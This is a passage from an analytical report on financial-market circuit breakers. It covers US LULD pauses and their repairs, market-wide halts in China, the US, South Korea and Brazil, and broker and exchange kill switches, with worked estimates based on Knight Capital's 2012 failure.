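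Fewer cancellations do not necessarily mean less harm, either. An investor whose stop-loss order sold 1,000 shares of RSP at $50 received at least $21,000 less than the underlying holdings were worth, and Nadig expected such trades to stand. Letting them stand protects the buyers but leaves the seller with the whole loss.

Judging by RSP and IVV, the pauses probably limited the first drop and then slowed the recovery. Neither effect mattered to long-term holders who did not trade that morning.

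### The repairs

The exchanges first changed the auction collars. In September 2015, NYSE Arca widened them to 10, 5 and 3 percent for the opening auction only (NYSE, 2015). In December it applied to use the same percentages for reopening auctions for an interim period of six months (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, Federal Register, 2015).

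In the earlier example of a fund that has to climb from $49 to $71, the wider collars would cut the upward pauses from six to four, but the fund would still reopen at a price that was clearly too low. A proper fix had to keep the fund closed until the auction could produce a reasonable price.

The main changes came through amendments to the LULD plan and matching changes to the exchanges' rules. The dates below come mostly from the filings listed in the SEC's notice of the Fifteenth Amendment.

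| Change | SEC approval | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Amendment: if a stock opens with quotes and no trade, the previous close becomes its first reference price | 21 April 2016 | 18 July 2016 |
| Twelfth Amendment: a pause lasts until the listing exchange reopens the stock, and no venue may resume without price bands | 19 January 2017 | Deadline of 30 November 2017 |
| Listing exchanges' rules: extend the pause if orders cannot be matched within set limits | 19 to 26 January 2017 | Planned together with the Twelfth Amendment |
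| Eighteenth Amendment: the plan becomes permanent | 11 April 2019 | |

The Tenth Amendment matters when the opening quotes are poor. If RSP had opened without a trade, on a bid of $59.22 and an offer of $75, the old midpoint rule would have set its reference price at $67.11, about 7 percent below its actual opening auction price. Measured against the resulting bands, a reasonable price would have looked like a sharp rise.

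Before the Twelfth Amendment, venues other than the listing exchange could resume trading without an auction once a pause had lasted ten minutes. The amendment put the listing exchange in charge of every reopening, by which the exchanges aimed to reduce repeated pauses. A fund whose buyers and sellers are far apart on price now stays closed longer, which gives more people time to place orders but makes holders wait longer to sell.

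This repair took more than two years, during which the known fault in how stocks restarted remained. The exchanges first promised the repair within six months of approval. The Fourteenth Amendment then moved the deadline to the end of September 2017, and the Fifteenth moved it to the end of November, because the consolidated tape's software was not ready.

Some repairs did not need an amendment. The NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders and changed its opening procedures so that computers could open more stocks on volatile days. NYSE Arca began checking that it had received price bands from the tape before resuming trading.

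The NYSE's report listed other ideas for further study, including a limit state longer than 15 seconds and a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities. Cornerstone asked whether a fund should be exempt from pauses when most of the shares it holds are trading normally. A longer limit state would give buyers more time to respond before a pause begins. The other two ideas would take account of the links between securities, whereas the LULD plan still treats each security separately.

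### When the exchanges' own systems fail

In August 2015 the exchanges' systems mostly followed their rules, and the rules produced a bad result. Faults in those systems can also trigger pauses.

On 24 January 2023, the NYSE started trading 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities at 9:30 without an opening auction. Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023) carries the exchange's statement. Without opening prices from the auction, the tape based each stock's price bands on its first eligible trade, which itself had no bands. Trading then paused in about 84 of the stocks. The NYSE later traced the fault to a manual error in its disaster-recovery set-up, the equipment meant to keep it running if its main systems failed.

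A stock that closed at $40 might have opened near that price in an auction. Without an auction to collect orders, its first trade might be at $34. That trade is a mistake, but the larger problem is that the bands now run from $32.30 to $35.70, so buyers who would pay $40 cannot trade with sellers who want $39. The price rises to the upper band and stays there, and trading pauses.

In this case a pause may have helped, because it gave the stock a reopening auction five minutes after it should have had an opening one. But the first trades had already done the harm. The Edge Singapore reported that the NYSE identified more than 250 affected stocks and declared some of the trades "null and void". The exchange cancelled trades that took place before the bands existed and too far from the reference price, which was the remedy used in 2010, on a smaller scale.

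On 3 June 2024 the consolidated tape sent out wrong price bands after the market opened. The NYSE said the error had paused trading in up to 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares were among the securities affected, and appeared to have fallen from more than $600,000 to $185.10. The NYSE cancelled the mistaken trades. The tape's operator suspected that a new software release had caused the error, and switched to a backup site still running the previous version.

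The operator's staff fixed the problem by going back to software they knew worked, which took far longer than a five-minute pause. The pauses did not give them time for the repair, since the tape kept running for every other stock while they worked. Every exchange takes its bands from the tape, so no exchange could avoid the error by bypassing its own systems. The Twelfth Amendment prevents a paused stock from resuming without price bands but does not protect against incorrect bands.

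## Market-wide halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

On 24 August 2015, some securities paused while related ones kept trading, so traders could no longer use the price of one to value the other. A market-wide halt should avoid that problem because it stops everything at once, but this has rarely been tested. The US rule stopped trading on one day in October 1997 and not again until March 2020, when it did so on four days. China's rule was in force for four trading days in January 2016. Prices on these days were mostly falling in response to news, so the halts are poor evidence of whether a halt can start before a software fault causes harm. They are better evidence of how far a halt reaches, whether people use the time and whether trading restarts safely.

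### Four trading days in China

China's rule took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move from the previous close in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent shortly after 1 p.m., and its loss reached 7 percent about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5 percent in about 12 minutes, and its loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after the halt ended. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

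The falls after the 15-minute halts were remarkably fast. Suppose the index typically moves 5 percent in a day, which would be very turbulent. China's trading day has 240 minutes, so the typical move over *t* minutes would be

5 × √(*t* ÷ 240) percent,

or a little under 0.5 percent in two minutes. On 7 January the index lost about 2 percent in that time. Ordinary turbulence is therefore an unlikely explanation. The magnet effect is a better one, since sellers had only 2 percentage points left before the exchanges locked them in until the next day. But sell orders also built up during the halt and could trade as soon as it ended, and people had other reasons to hurry. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

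The evidence that traders rushed to sell before the halts is weaker than the episode's reputation suggests. Later in 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited "some evidence from China" that selling intensified as the index approached a 7 percent fall, and it recommended raising the first US trigger from 7 to 10 percent. But researchers have only two days of halts to study, and they cannot observe how those days would have gone without the rule. The model by Chen and colleagues shows how a rush could arise before a closure that lasts for the rest of the day, but not how much of the selling in China such a rush caused.

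China's rule, like the US rule in 1997, set its two triggers close together and ended trading for the day at the second. According to the MWCB Working Group, the general view after the 1997 US halts was that these features may have added to the selling once the first halt ended. The current US triggers are further apart.

### The four American halts

Worries about COVID-19 had been pushing US share prices down since late February 2020. Over the weekend before Monday 9 March, oil prices collapsed after Saudi Arabia announced plans to raise output, and S&P 500 futures fell by their overnight limit of 5 percent. The S&P 500 hit the 7 percent trigger that morning and on three more days over the next week and a half.

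| Date | Index reached 7% | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point, after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after most of the fall had happened overnight. Connault (2020), of the stock exchange IEX, found that on 9 March SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was already down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m. The index opened only 3.6 percent down because, as in August 2015, it used old prices for stocks that had not yet traded that day. Three seconds into the session, only 200 of the 369 NYSE stocks in the index had traded. Connault estimates that with current prices for every stock, the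 halt would have begun at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier than it did.

After August 2015, S&P Dow Jones Indices began to use trades from all exchanges, which probably shortened the delay in 2020. A trigger based on SPY's price would have been faster, but also easier to set off by accident. On 21 December 2020 a burst of orders moved SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden drop could halt more than 9,000 securities because of a fault in one. The Working Group therefore preferred to keep the slower but more reliable index.

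On 16 March the halt began one second into the session, before the vast majority of S&P 500 stocks had held an opening auction, so the auction after the halt was their first of the day. Optiver, a trading firm, complains in its position paper *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the rule produced two auctions back to back and delayed the opening for no good reason, but most S&P 500 stocks did not have two auctions. The halt worked like one of Tokyo's delayed openings, which Kasahara and Yamada found to have a calming effect, except that it applied to every stock, including those whose buyers and sellers were ready to trade.

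The halt on 18 March was the only one that interrupted a normal trading day. The index rose at first, began to drop at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the trigger. In the last few minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of securities. In 1998, SEC staff wrote that halts should be reserved for abrupt declines that threaten to exhaust the market's liquidity. Quotes were more volatile than usual on 18 March, but the case for a halt was weak by that standard.

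### How far the halts reached

Within the stock market, the halts worked as the rule requires. On each day, the NYSE opened its conference call before the index had fallen 7 percent, and the exchanges then halted all of the more than 9,000 listed securities, though not at the same instant. Connault found a 9 March trade in eBay on NYSE Arca more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's listing exchange, had halted the stock.

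Options and futures took longer to halt. The options exchanges halted about 900,000 separate contracts and cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the four triggers. CME halts index futures by hand and was about a minute late each time. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime, and CME let all of those trades stand.

The two exchange groups treated late trades differently, which could hurt someone who used both markets. If a dealer sold call options to a customer ten seconds after the trigger and bought futures to cover the risk, the options exchange would cancel the sale, but the dealer would still own the futures and could not sell them until the halt ended. Market makers said fear of partial cancellations was one reason they stayed out of the market in August 2015.

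S&P 500 futures fell to their 5 percent limit overnight before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March 2020. They could still trade, but not at a lower price, while SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index, had no such limit. According to Optiver, SPY kept falling and the price gap between the two exceeded 2 percent. When the stock market opened at 9:30 and the limit lifted, futures dropped to SPY's level each time.

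Investors who relied on futures to protect themselves could not do so at a realistic price, and some sold SPY instead. SPY's share of trading in S&P 500 products rose from 4 to 20 percent. Total trading clearly shrank a lot, but Optiver describes the drop inconsistently, as half, nearly 90 percent, and a fall from $45 billion to $2 billion an hour, which would be 96 percent. Optiver makes its living from this kind of trading, so it has an interest in keeping futures open, but a limit on only one of two linked products would be expected to cause the gap it describes.

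### What traders did with the 15 minutes

Connault's records show activity throughout the halt on 9 March. On Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, traders kept adding orders in the stocks and funds that each exchange lists. They could cancel orders in securities listed elsewhere but not add them, and those cancellations peaked between 9:40:30 and 9:43.

The timing of new orders on Nasdaq suggests that information mattered more than the length of the halt. Nasdaq first published the imbalance between buy and sell orders at 9:44:13, ten minutes into the halt, and new orders surged at that moment. NYSE Arca published imbalances from the start and had no such peak. This fits Greenwald and Stein's argument that a halt helps by letting buyers learn how much selling they face. Many Nasdaq traders seem to have waited ten minutes for that information, which left them five minutes to use it.

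During the halt, the consolidated tape carried almost no updates because there were no trades or official best prices to report. Only subscribers to the exchanges' own data feeds could watch the order books, which were hard to read. Just before the fund QQQ reopened, for example, the highest bid on Nasdaq was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Such orders would normally trade with each other at once, but exchanges don't match orders during a halt. About 25,000 shares on each side were waiting to trade at around $193.

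It is harder to tell whether people made the decisions. Connault points out that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so a long halt makes sense only if humans use it. At some moments traders cancelled many orders together when nothing else was happening in the market, which could equally have been a person stepping in or a program on a timer. Connault concludes that traders would have to say whether the time was useful.

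Traders who advised the Working Group said the halts helped them learn how the exchanges' rules differed on entering orders, cancelling them and limiting the reopening price. They were unsure of these differences at the first halt but knew them by the later ones. S&P 500 stocks reopened fastest on 18 March. The Working Group gives this experience as one possible reason, and another is that every stock had already been trading that day. Firms could have learned the rules in a test before the crash.

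Nobody could have corrected the cause of these falls in 15 minutes. The news that turned the market came from governments and central banks over several days. On 16 March prices fell again in the last 35 minutes of trading, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. The index gained 6 percent the next day, when the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme and the White House backed payments to households. Traders had also expected the first three halts for hours, so the extra 15 minutes gave them little more time to think.

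### Whether the halts calmed trading

The Working Group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and did no harm. The group was not neutral, because the exchanges and FINRA were assessing rules they had written and halts they had run. Its advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms (Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu). However, its members and advisers knew the market well and had access to data that outsiders lacked.

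Their main evidence is that quoted share prices, which had been jumping from second to second in the morning, settled down soon after the reopening auctions. The report concludes that volatility then was close to its level in January 2020, before the crisis. Its detailed analysis supports this only for ETPs; for other securities, volatility settled at the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

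Even without the exaggeration, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a halt from what would have happened anyway. Quotes are usually most volatile just after the opening, when three of the halts occurred. Researchers also cannot compare the halted stocks with similar ones that kept trading, as the better studies of single-stock pauses do, because a market-wide halt stops every stock.

The evidence on auctions has a similar weakness. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the opening and reopening auctions together were on average about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January. The Working Group took this to mean that the halts had not made liquidity disappear. But on the four halt days, SPY traded roughly five to nine times as many shares before the opening as in January, so an auction of January's size was probably small relative to the amount people wanted to trade.

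The index fell a further 1 to 5 percentage points after every halt. This alone does not show that the halts failed, because a halt should not prevent a fall that reflects bad news, and on 18 March the index recovered almost half of its loss before the close. But the figures also do not show that the halts brought back enough buyers to stop the fall.

The reopenings went fairly well. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, so the longest interruption was about half an hour. The five firms that had been most active in January accounted for a larger share of trading in almost all the reopening auctions than in the opening auctions. Restarting safely therefore depended heavily on a few firms being willing to trade.

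Some funds fared worse, as they had in August 2015. Connault's IEX analysis, *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 2*, compares two funds on 9 March. SPY last traded at $276.35 before the halt and reopened at $276.30. VDE, a fund of energy companies, last traded at $45.84. NYSE Arca extended its auction three times because the matching price was outside the collars, and the fund reopened at $54.00, almost half an hour after the halt began. Sixteen seconds later it paused again, so it must have reached a price band almost at once.

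Auction extensions were among the changes made after August 2015, and they seem to have helped. On the four halt days, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX extended an auction when the price fell outside their collars, and Nasdaq did not. ETPs covered by the extensions were less likely to be paused within half an hour of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, which could explain part of the difference.

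Outside studies do not settle the question. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a 2022 press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarises a study of stocks near the bottom of the S&P 500 and just outside it. The study found that after the March 2020 halts, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Index membership made no difference, but trading stopped in both groups, so the study's conclusion about the halts also rests on comparing the market before and after them. The study also found that firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock ones. This less flattering result is more credible because the federation is the exchanges' trade body.

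The academic evidence closest to March 2020 covers single-stock pauses. Moise's *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* studied LULD pauses from January to April 2020 and excluded the market-wide halts. Prices reversed after 76 percent of pauses in Tier 1 securities and 79 percent in Tier 2, so most pauses came from a temporary shortage of orders rather than from news.

Moise also compared securities that paused with securities that entered a limit state or a straddle state but kept trading. Spreads were wider in those that paused. The difference may overstate the harm from pausing, since a security that avoids a pause has usually found willing buyers or sellers within seconds. She nevertheless credits circuit breakers with preventing crashes during the pandemic, which her comparisons do not test.

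One of Moise's results supports stopping the whole market together. On days when more S&P 500 stocks paused, SPY had larger sudden price jumps, even after she allowed for the volatility traders expected. Moise suggests that SPY's price becomes less closely tied to the prices of its holdings when some of them pause and SPY keeps trading. A market-wide halt stops the fund and its holdings at the same time. After August 2015, the NYSE's report suggested studying a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities. But only four S&P 500 stocks had paused before the four halts of March 2020, three on 9 March and one on 18 March, so a trigger that counted paused S&P 500 stocks would not have stopped trading on any of those days.

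### The search for a magnet effect

The Working Group also rejected the subcommittee's warning about China. It found no evidence that the 7 and 13 percent triggers pull prices toward them, reasoning that the index kept falling after each halt and stopped at levels unrelated to the triggers. But the magnet effect concerns how fast traders sell before a halt, and how far prices fall afterwards is weak evidence about that.

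Two near misses are more relevant. On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07 percent and then rebounded without a halt. On 16 March it came within one percentage point of the 13 percent trigger before rebounding. A strong magnet effect would have made both rebounds less likely, but they are unsurprising if the effect is weak, because even on a turbulent day a price 1 percent above its trigger usually doesn't reach it in the next half hour.

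The federation's study tested the idea more directly and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade. However, there was only one second of trading to examine before the halt on 16 March. There were four and six minutes before those on 9 and 12 March respectively, and opening auctions were still going on during that time. Only the halt on 18 March came after a long period of normal trading.

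The findings from 2020 may also reflect a milder rule than China's. An investor who failed to sell before a US halt had to wait about 15 minutes, while one in Shanghai had to wait until the next day. In Ackert and colleagues' laboratory market, students rushed to trade only when a halt would end trading for the period. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, the only one that ends the American trading day, because the index has never come near it under the current rule.

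### What changed afterwards

Nasdaq acted first, changing its reopening process on 13 March, between the second and third halts (Reuters, *Nasdaq adjusts stock reopening procedure after coronavirus volatility*). It later adopted auction collars with extensions for market-wide halts, as NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX already had.

The larger changes were to futures trading. CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent, began restarting futures before shares after a halt, and added a narrower moving limit of 3.5 percent to slow sudden overnight moves. The wider limit only delays the point at which the prices of futures and SPY diverge. Optiver wanted futures trading to stop for 10 minutes at the limit and reopen through an auction. It also wanted the stock and futures markets to coordinate their halts before the opening, as they do during the day.

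The Working Group made four recommendations. It wanted the 2012 rules to become permanent without changes, and the NYSE applied for this in July 2021, adopting the group's conclusions in the notice that the SEC published. It asked the exchanges to reduce the number of trades reported after a halt has begun. It also recommended that designated firms take part in at least one test of market-wide halts a year, as the NYSE had required since 2018. Finally, it asked for an independent backup for calculating the index, because S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it in three data centres but no separate organisation could take over if the company's own calculation failed.

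The exchanges kept the trigger at 7 percent, the halt at 15 minutes and the start of protection at 9:30. After 9 March some members of the industry task force that preceded the Working Group doubted that halts so early in the day made sense. They considered starting the rule at 9:45 or setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, but changed their minds as further halts went smoothly. They were also reluctant to leave the market less protected at the opening, when prices are most volatile and technical problems often appear. Keeping the rule unchanged seems right for automated failures, since the faults at Knight in 2012 and the NYSE in 2023 both occurred at the opening.

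Optiver proposed measuring falls from the opening auction instead of the previous close, with triggers at 4, 8 and 12 percent. This would prevent a halt one second into the session. But if the index opened 9 percent down, trading would not stop until it was 12.6 percent below the previous close.

### South Korea and Brazil in 2026

Market-wide halts have since become common in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Korea Exchange stopped trading in its main market, the KOSPI, at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November 2026, for the tenth time that year. By contrast, India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts only six halts in all the years before 2026, the most recent of which was in August 2024. (The counts for July 2026 are uncertain by one.)

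| Market | First halt | Next halt | Trading can end for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| United States | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |
| South Korea | 8%, 20 minutes | 15% | 20% |
| Brazil | 10%, 30 minutes | 15%, one hour | 20%, for as long as the exchange decides |

The Korean falls followed news, as the American ones had. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributes the halt of 28 July to doubts about technology companies' spending on AI, and the newspaper's report of 13 July links that day's halt to fighting between the United States and Iran. Between 6 July and 15 October the KOSPI lost 31 percent, and trading was halted at least four times. Ten halts in a year could mean that the 8 percent trigger is too tight for such a volatile market. They could also mean that the trigger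 attracts selling, but an unusually bad year would produce the same count.

During Korea's 20-minute market-wide halt, traders can cancel orders but cannot enter new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). A firm with a faulty program could therefore withdraw its mistaken orders while the program is unable to send more. The exchange also has a "sidecar", which blocks selling by trading programs for five minutes when index futures fall sharply. The exchange used it at 10:23 a.m. on 7 July, but the market-wide halt still followed at 1:51 p.m. The sidecar specifically targets automated trading, but it does not distinguish faulty programs from working ones.

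Brazil's exchange, B3, halted trading on 26 October 2026 as investors reacted to President Lula's re-election the day before. Prices in the opening auction implied that the Ibovespa index would open more than 20 percent down, so B3 announced a 30-minute halt before anybody could trade at those prices, as it explained in Exame's *B3 acionou circuit breaker na pré-abertura* (2026). The index reopened about 17 percent down.

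B3's published rules call for a one-hour halt if the index is down 15 percent after the first reopening, but trading continued at 16 percent down. When the Brazilian magazine asked why, B3 said that it would stop trading again only at 20 percent. Anyone who had relied on the published rule, for instance by holding back bids until the halt, had planned for a halt that did not come. The Ibovespa fell as much as 17.3 percent that day and closed down 13.9 percent, according to Exame's *Ibovespa fecha em baixa de 13,9%, maior queda diária em 6 anos* (2026).

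The halt also covered only B3's own market. Exame's *B3 aciona circuit breaker pela primeira vez desde 2020* (2026) reports that the main US-listed fund of Brazilian shares was already down 19.6 percent in overnight trading in the early hours of 26 October. A national halt cannot stop trading in such a fund, and investors who need to sell while the home market is closed can turn to it. Brazilian shares kept falling for the rest of the week and ended it 18.1 percent lower, according to Exame's *Ibovespa cai 18% desde reeleição de Lula* (2026).

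## Kill switches: rules, design and record

A kill switch stops only the firm whose systems have failed, whereas the halts in South Korea and Brazil stopped every investor in the market, including those whose systems were working properly. A kill switch is therefore the more natural remedy for a failure like Knight Capital's in 2012, when one firm's software did the damage and the rest of the market had no reason to close. The evidence on kill switches is relevant to all four tests, but mostly to whether a stop comes before the harm is done and whether it reaches everywhere the failure can spread.

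### What US rules require and what exchanges offer

The main US requirement, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), is older than Knight's failure. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so in the broker's name. Some brokers allowed "naked" access, in which customers' orders went straight to the exchange without any check by the broker. The SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent orders worth $720 million.

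The rule requires a broker to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order looks erroneous or would exceed a credit or capital limit the broker has set in advance. With limited exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself. It must also review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule does not mention kill switches, but the SEC interprets it as covering emergencies too, as it showed when it later faulted Knight for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

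The exchanges' kill switches came about separately. After an interruption in the trading of Nasdaq-listed securities on 22 August 2013, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, met with the heads of the exchanges. According to the SEC (2013), they were to propose rules for kill switches that would "allow exchanges to shut down trading" when technology failed. Their reply that November, FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure*, reports that the stock exchanges had spent a year trying to agree on a common switch and had not finished. The options exchanges already had switches and promised to improve them.

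Nasdaq filed its kill switch rule for the stock market in February 2014 and planned to offer the switch from 1 March. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2014) describes the switch as optional and free. The 2013 plan had referred to exchanges shutting down trading, but Nasdaq's rule let each firm decide whether to set a limit and how high. A firm could comply with US rules without using the switch, provided its own controls satisfied the Market Access Rule. Five years later MRX, one of Nasdaq's options exchanges, still described its switch as "not mandatory" (SEC, 2019).

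The CFTC came closer to requiring kill switches for futures. Its proposed Regulation AT, published in 2015, would have required trading firms, their clearing brokers and the exchanges to have risk controls, including systems for cancelling orders. Firms objected most strongly to a provision that would have given the CFTC access to their trading programs' source code. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three short principles instead. These require futures exchanges to make rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, to check every electronic order before it trades, using controls they consider adequate, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

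### What European rules require

The EU requires both trading firms and trading venues to be able to cancel orders in an emergency. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it should be able to cancel only a faulty program's orders. ESMA restated the cancellation requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017) when asked whether firms needed a single button for every order in every asset class.

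A companion regulation, 2017/584, covers the venues. The FCA Handbook's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* (2017) reproduces its Article 18 for the UK. The article requires a venue to be able to suspend a member's access, either on its own initiative or at the request of parties including the member and a regulator. The venue must also be able to cancel the member's unexecuted orders when the member cannot delete them for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension.

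| Rule or tool | Who it applies to | What it provides | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule, 2010 | Brokers | Blocks orders that look erroneous or exceed preset limits | Yes |
| Nasdaq kill switch, 2014 | Firms that sign up | Cuts the firm off from Nasdaq above a limit it has chosen | No |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Trading firms | Cancels any or all of the firm's open orders on all venues | Yes |
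| EU Regulation 2017/584 | Trading venues | Suspends a member and cancels its open orders | Yes |
| CFTC principles, 2020 | Futures exchanges | Checks every electronic order before it trades | Yes, but the exchange chooses the checks |

A kill switch needs to stop a program from sending new orders as well as cancel its open ones. If the program's orders trade at once, few will still be open when somebody cancels, and the program will send more a moment later. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers only cancelling, so a firm with a runaway program also has to stop the program or have the venues suspend it. The regulation also requires checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts and further controls after trading.

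### How the Nasdaq switch works

Every firm on Nasdaq trades under one or more market participant identifiers, codes that the exchange uses to identify whose order it is. To use Nasdaq's kill switch, a firm sets a dollar limit for an identifier, and Nasdaq adds up the value of that identifier's trades during the day. Nasdaq emails the firm when the total passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. Once the total exceeds the limit, Nasdaq blocks new orders by closing the connections through which the identifier sends them, cancels its open orders and alerts operations staff. The main exception is orders in the opening and closing auctions. These stay in place during the last minutes before the auction, when nobody may cancel.

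The limit applies to each identifier rather than to the whole firm, so a firm with five identifiers and a $100 million limit on each can trade $500 million before Nasdaq cuts it off completely. If a firm's desks all share one identifier, they also share one limit, and a fault at one desk stops them all.

Nasdaq runs three US stock exchanges and keeps a separate kill-switch total for each. Orders that Nasdaq passes on to another exchange do not count towards the limit, and the switch does not cancel them. Nasdaq calls the switch a "post trade, best efforts process", meaning that it counts trades after they happen and does not promise to stop at exactly the limit. A firm that wants to stop immediately can lower its limit below the day's running total, which trips the switch.

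A firm can trip a kill switch by hand only if the fault in its systems hasn't also disabled its means of doing so. Until 2019, members of the exchange MRX sent the kill message through the same connections that carried their orders. MRX then added a separate screen, which it said would not depend on "the integrity of the member's own systems". The message still waits in the same queue as other messages, so orders that reached the exchange earlier can trade against the member first. Market makers also have a reason to hesitate, because MRX can still discipline them if pulling their quotes makes them miss their daily quoting requirement.

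Under the 2014 rule, a firm whose kill switch had tripped had to telephone Nasdaq's staff and explain why it had tripped and why it was safe to let the firm back in. An LULD pause, by contrast, ends when the listing exchange can match orders at an acceptable price, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Requiring an explanation gives the firm a reason to look for the fault before it resumes, although exchange staff can hardly verify over the telephone what the firm tells them about its software.

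After a kill switch stops its trading, a firm still holds the positions it has already built up. It is therefore not quite in a safe state, meaning one in which a stopped system can stay for a while without causing harm. A firm left with $100 million of unwanted shares loses $5 million if they fall 5 percent while it looks for the fault.

### When a limit would have stopped Knight

The SEC's order on Knight gives enough detail to estimate what such a limit would have achieved. By the time Knight stopped its order router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. A gross limit adds the two together, which makes $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is

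$6,650 million ÷ 45 ≈ $148 million a minute,

or about $2.5 million a second. A limit of $500 million would have tripped after 500 ÷ 148 ≈ 3.4 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the position. Knight lost $460 million on $6.65 billion, or about 7 cents on the dollar.

| Gross limit | Trips after | Position left, as a share of the actual one | Approximate loss |
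|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 0.03% | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | 1.5% | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 min 23 s | 7.5% | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 min 46 s | 15% | $69 million |
| $2 billion | 13 min 32 s | 30% | $138 million |

The firm would have been left with a position equal to the limit plus whatever traded before the block took effect. A five-second delay would have added about $12 million. That hardly matters for a $1 billion limit, but with a $2 million limit the final position would have been about seven times the limit.

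Knight's position grew unevenly. The faulty code ran on one server until technicians removed the new code from the other seven, so trading was probably slower at first. If so, each limit would have tripped later than the table shows, but at the same position. A limit on the value of trades, like Nasdaq's, might also have tripped somewhat earlier if Knight traded more than it ended up holding.

The warning emails would have helped only if the limit had been large. With a limit of $1 billion, the first email would have gone out after 3 minutes 23 seconds, and the switch would have tripped 3 minutes 23 seconds after that. With a limit of $100 million, Knight's staff, who had already overlooked 97 emails that morning, would have had 20 seconds to open the email, understand it and act.

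A limit is much weaker when each exchange counts trades separately. Suppose Knight's trades had gone to ten exchanges, each with its own $100 million limit. Knight could have traded $1 billion before all ten cut it off. At the same overall pace, that would have taken 6 minutes 46 seconds, compared with 41 seconds to reach a single $100 million limit. If one exchange had cut Knight off early, the router might have sent the next orders to the other nine, as sellers could in 2010 when the NYSE slowed trading and its competitors did not. An exchange without a limit would have let the program continue indefinitely.

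A net limit, which subtracts sales from purchases, would have been even worse. Knight's net position was only $350 million, because the router was buying some stocks and selling others. A net limit of $500 million would never have tripped, and one of $100 million would have tripped after about 13 minutes, when the gross position was already $1.9 billion. In its 2014 rule, Nasdaq called its limit "net" but described it as the value of executed orders, without giving a formula. By 2020 Nasdaq offered two gross limits, one that counts only trades and one that also counts open orders.

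### Why a low limit stops sound trading

The lowest possible limit, which the table seems to support, could shut down a program that is only busy, because a counter that adds up trades can't always tell a busy program from a faulty one. According to the SEC, Knight accounted for about 10 percent of US trading in listed stocks, and the router that failed accounted for 1 percent or more. Suppose $200 billion of shares change hands in a day. The router would then trade at least $2 billion on an ordinary day, so any daily limit below $2 billion would shut it down even when nothing was wrong. With a $2 billion limit, however, the faulty code would have run for more than 13 minutes. A limit that allowed for the whole firm's trading would have to exceed $20 billion, which the faulty code never came close to reaching.

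A limit on the daily total is also loosest at the opening, when the count starts from zero, and that is when Knight's fault struck. Firms could partly solve this by changing their limits during the day, which Nasdaq allows. The router's $2 billion comes to about $5 million a minute over the trading day. A limit that started at $50 million and rose by $10 million a minute would allow twice that pace, and Knight's code would have hit it in about 22 seconds.

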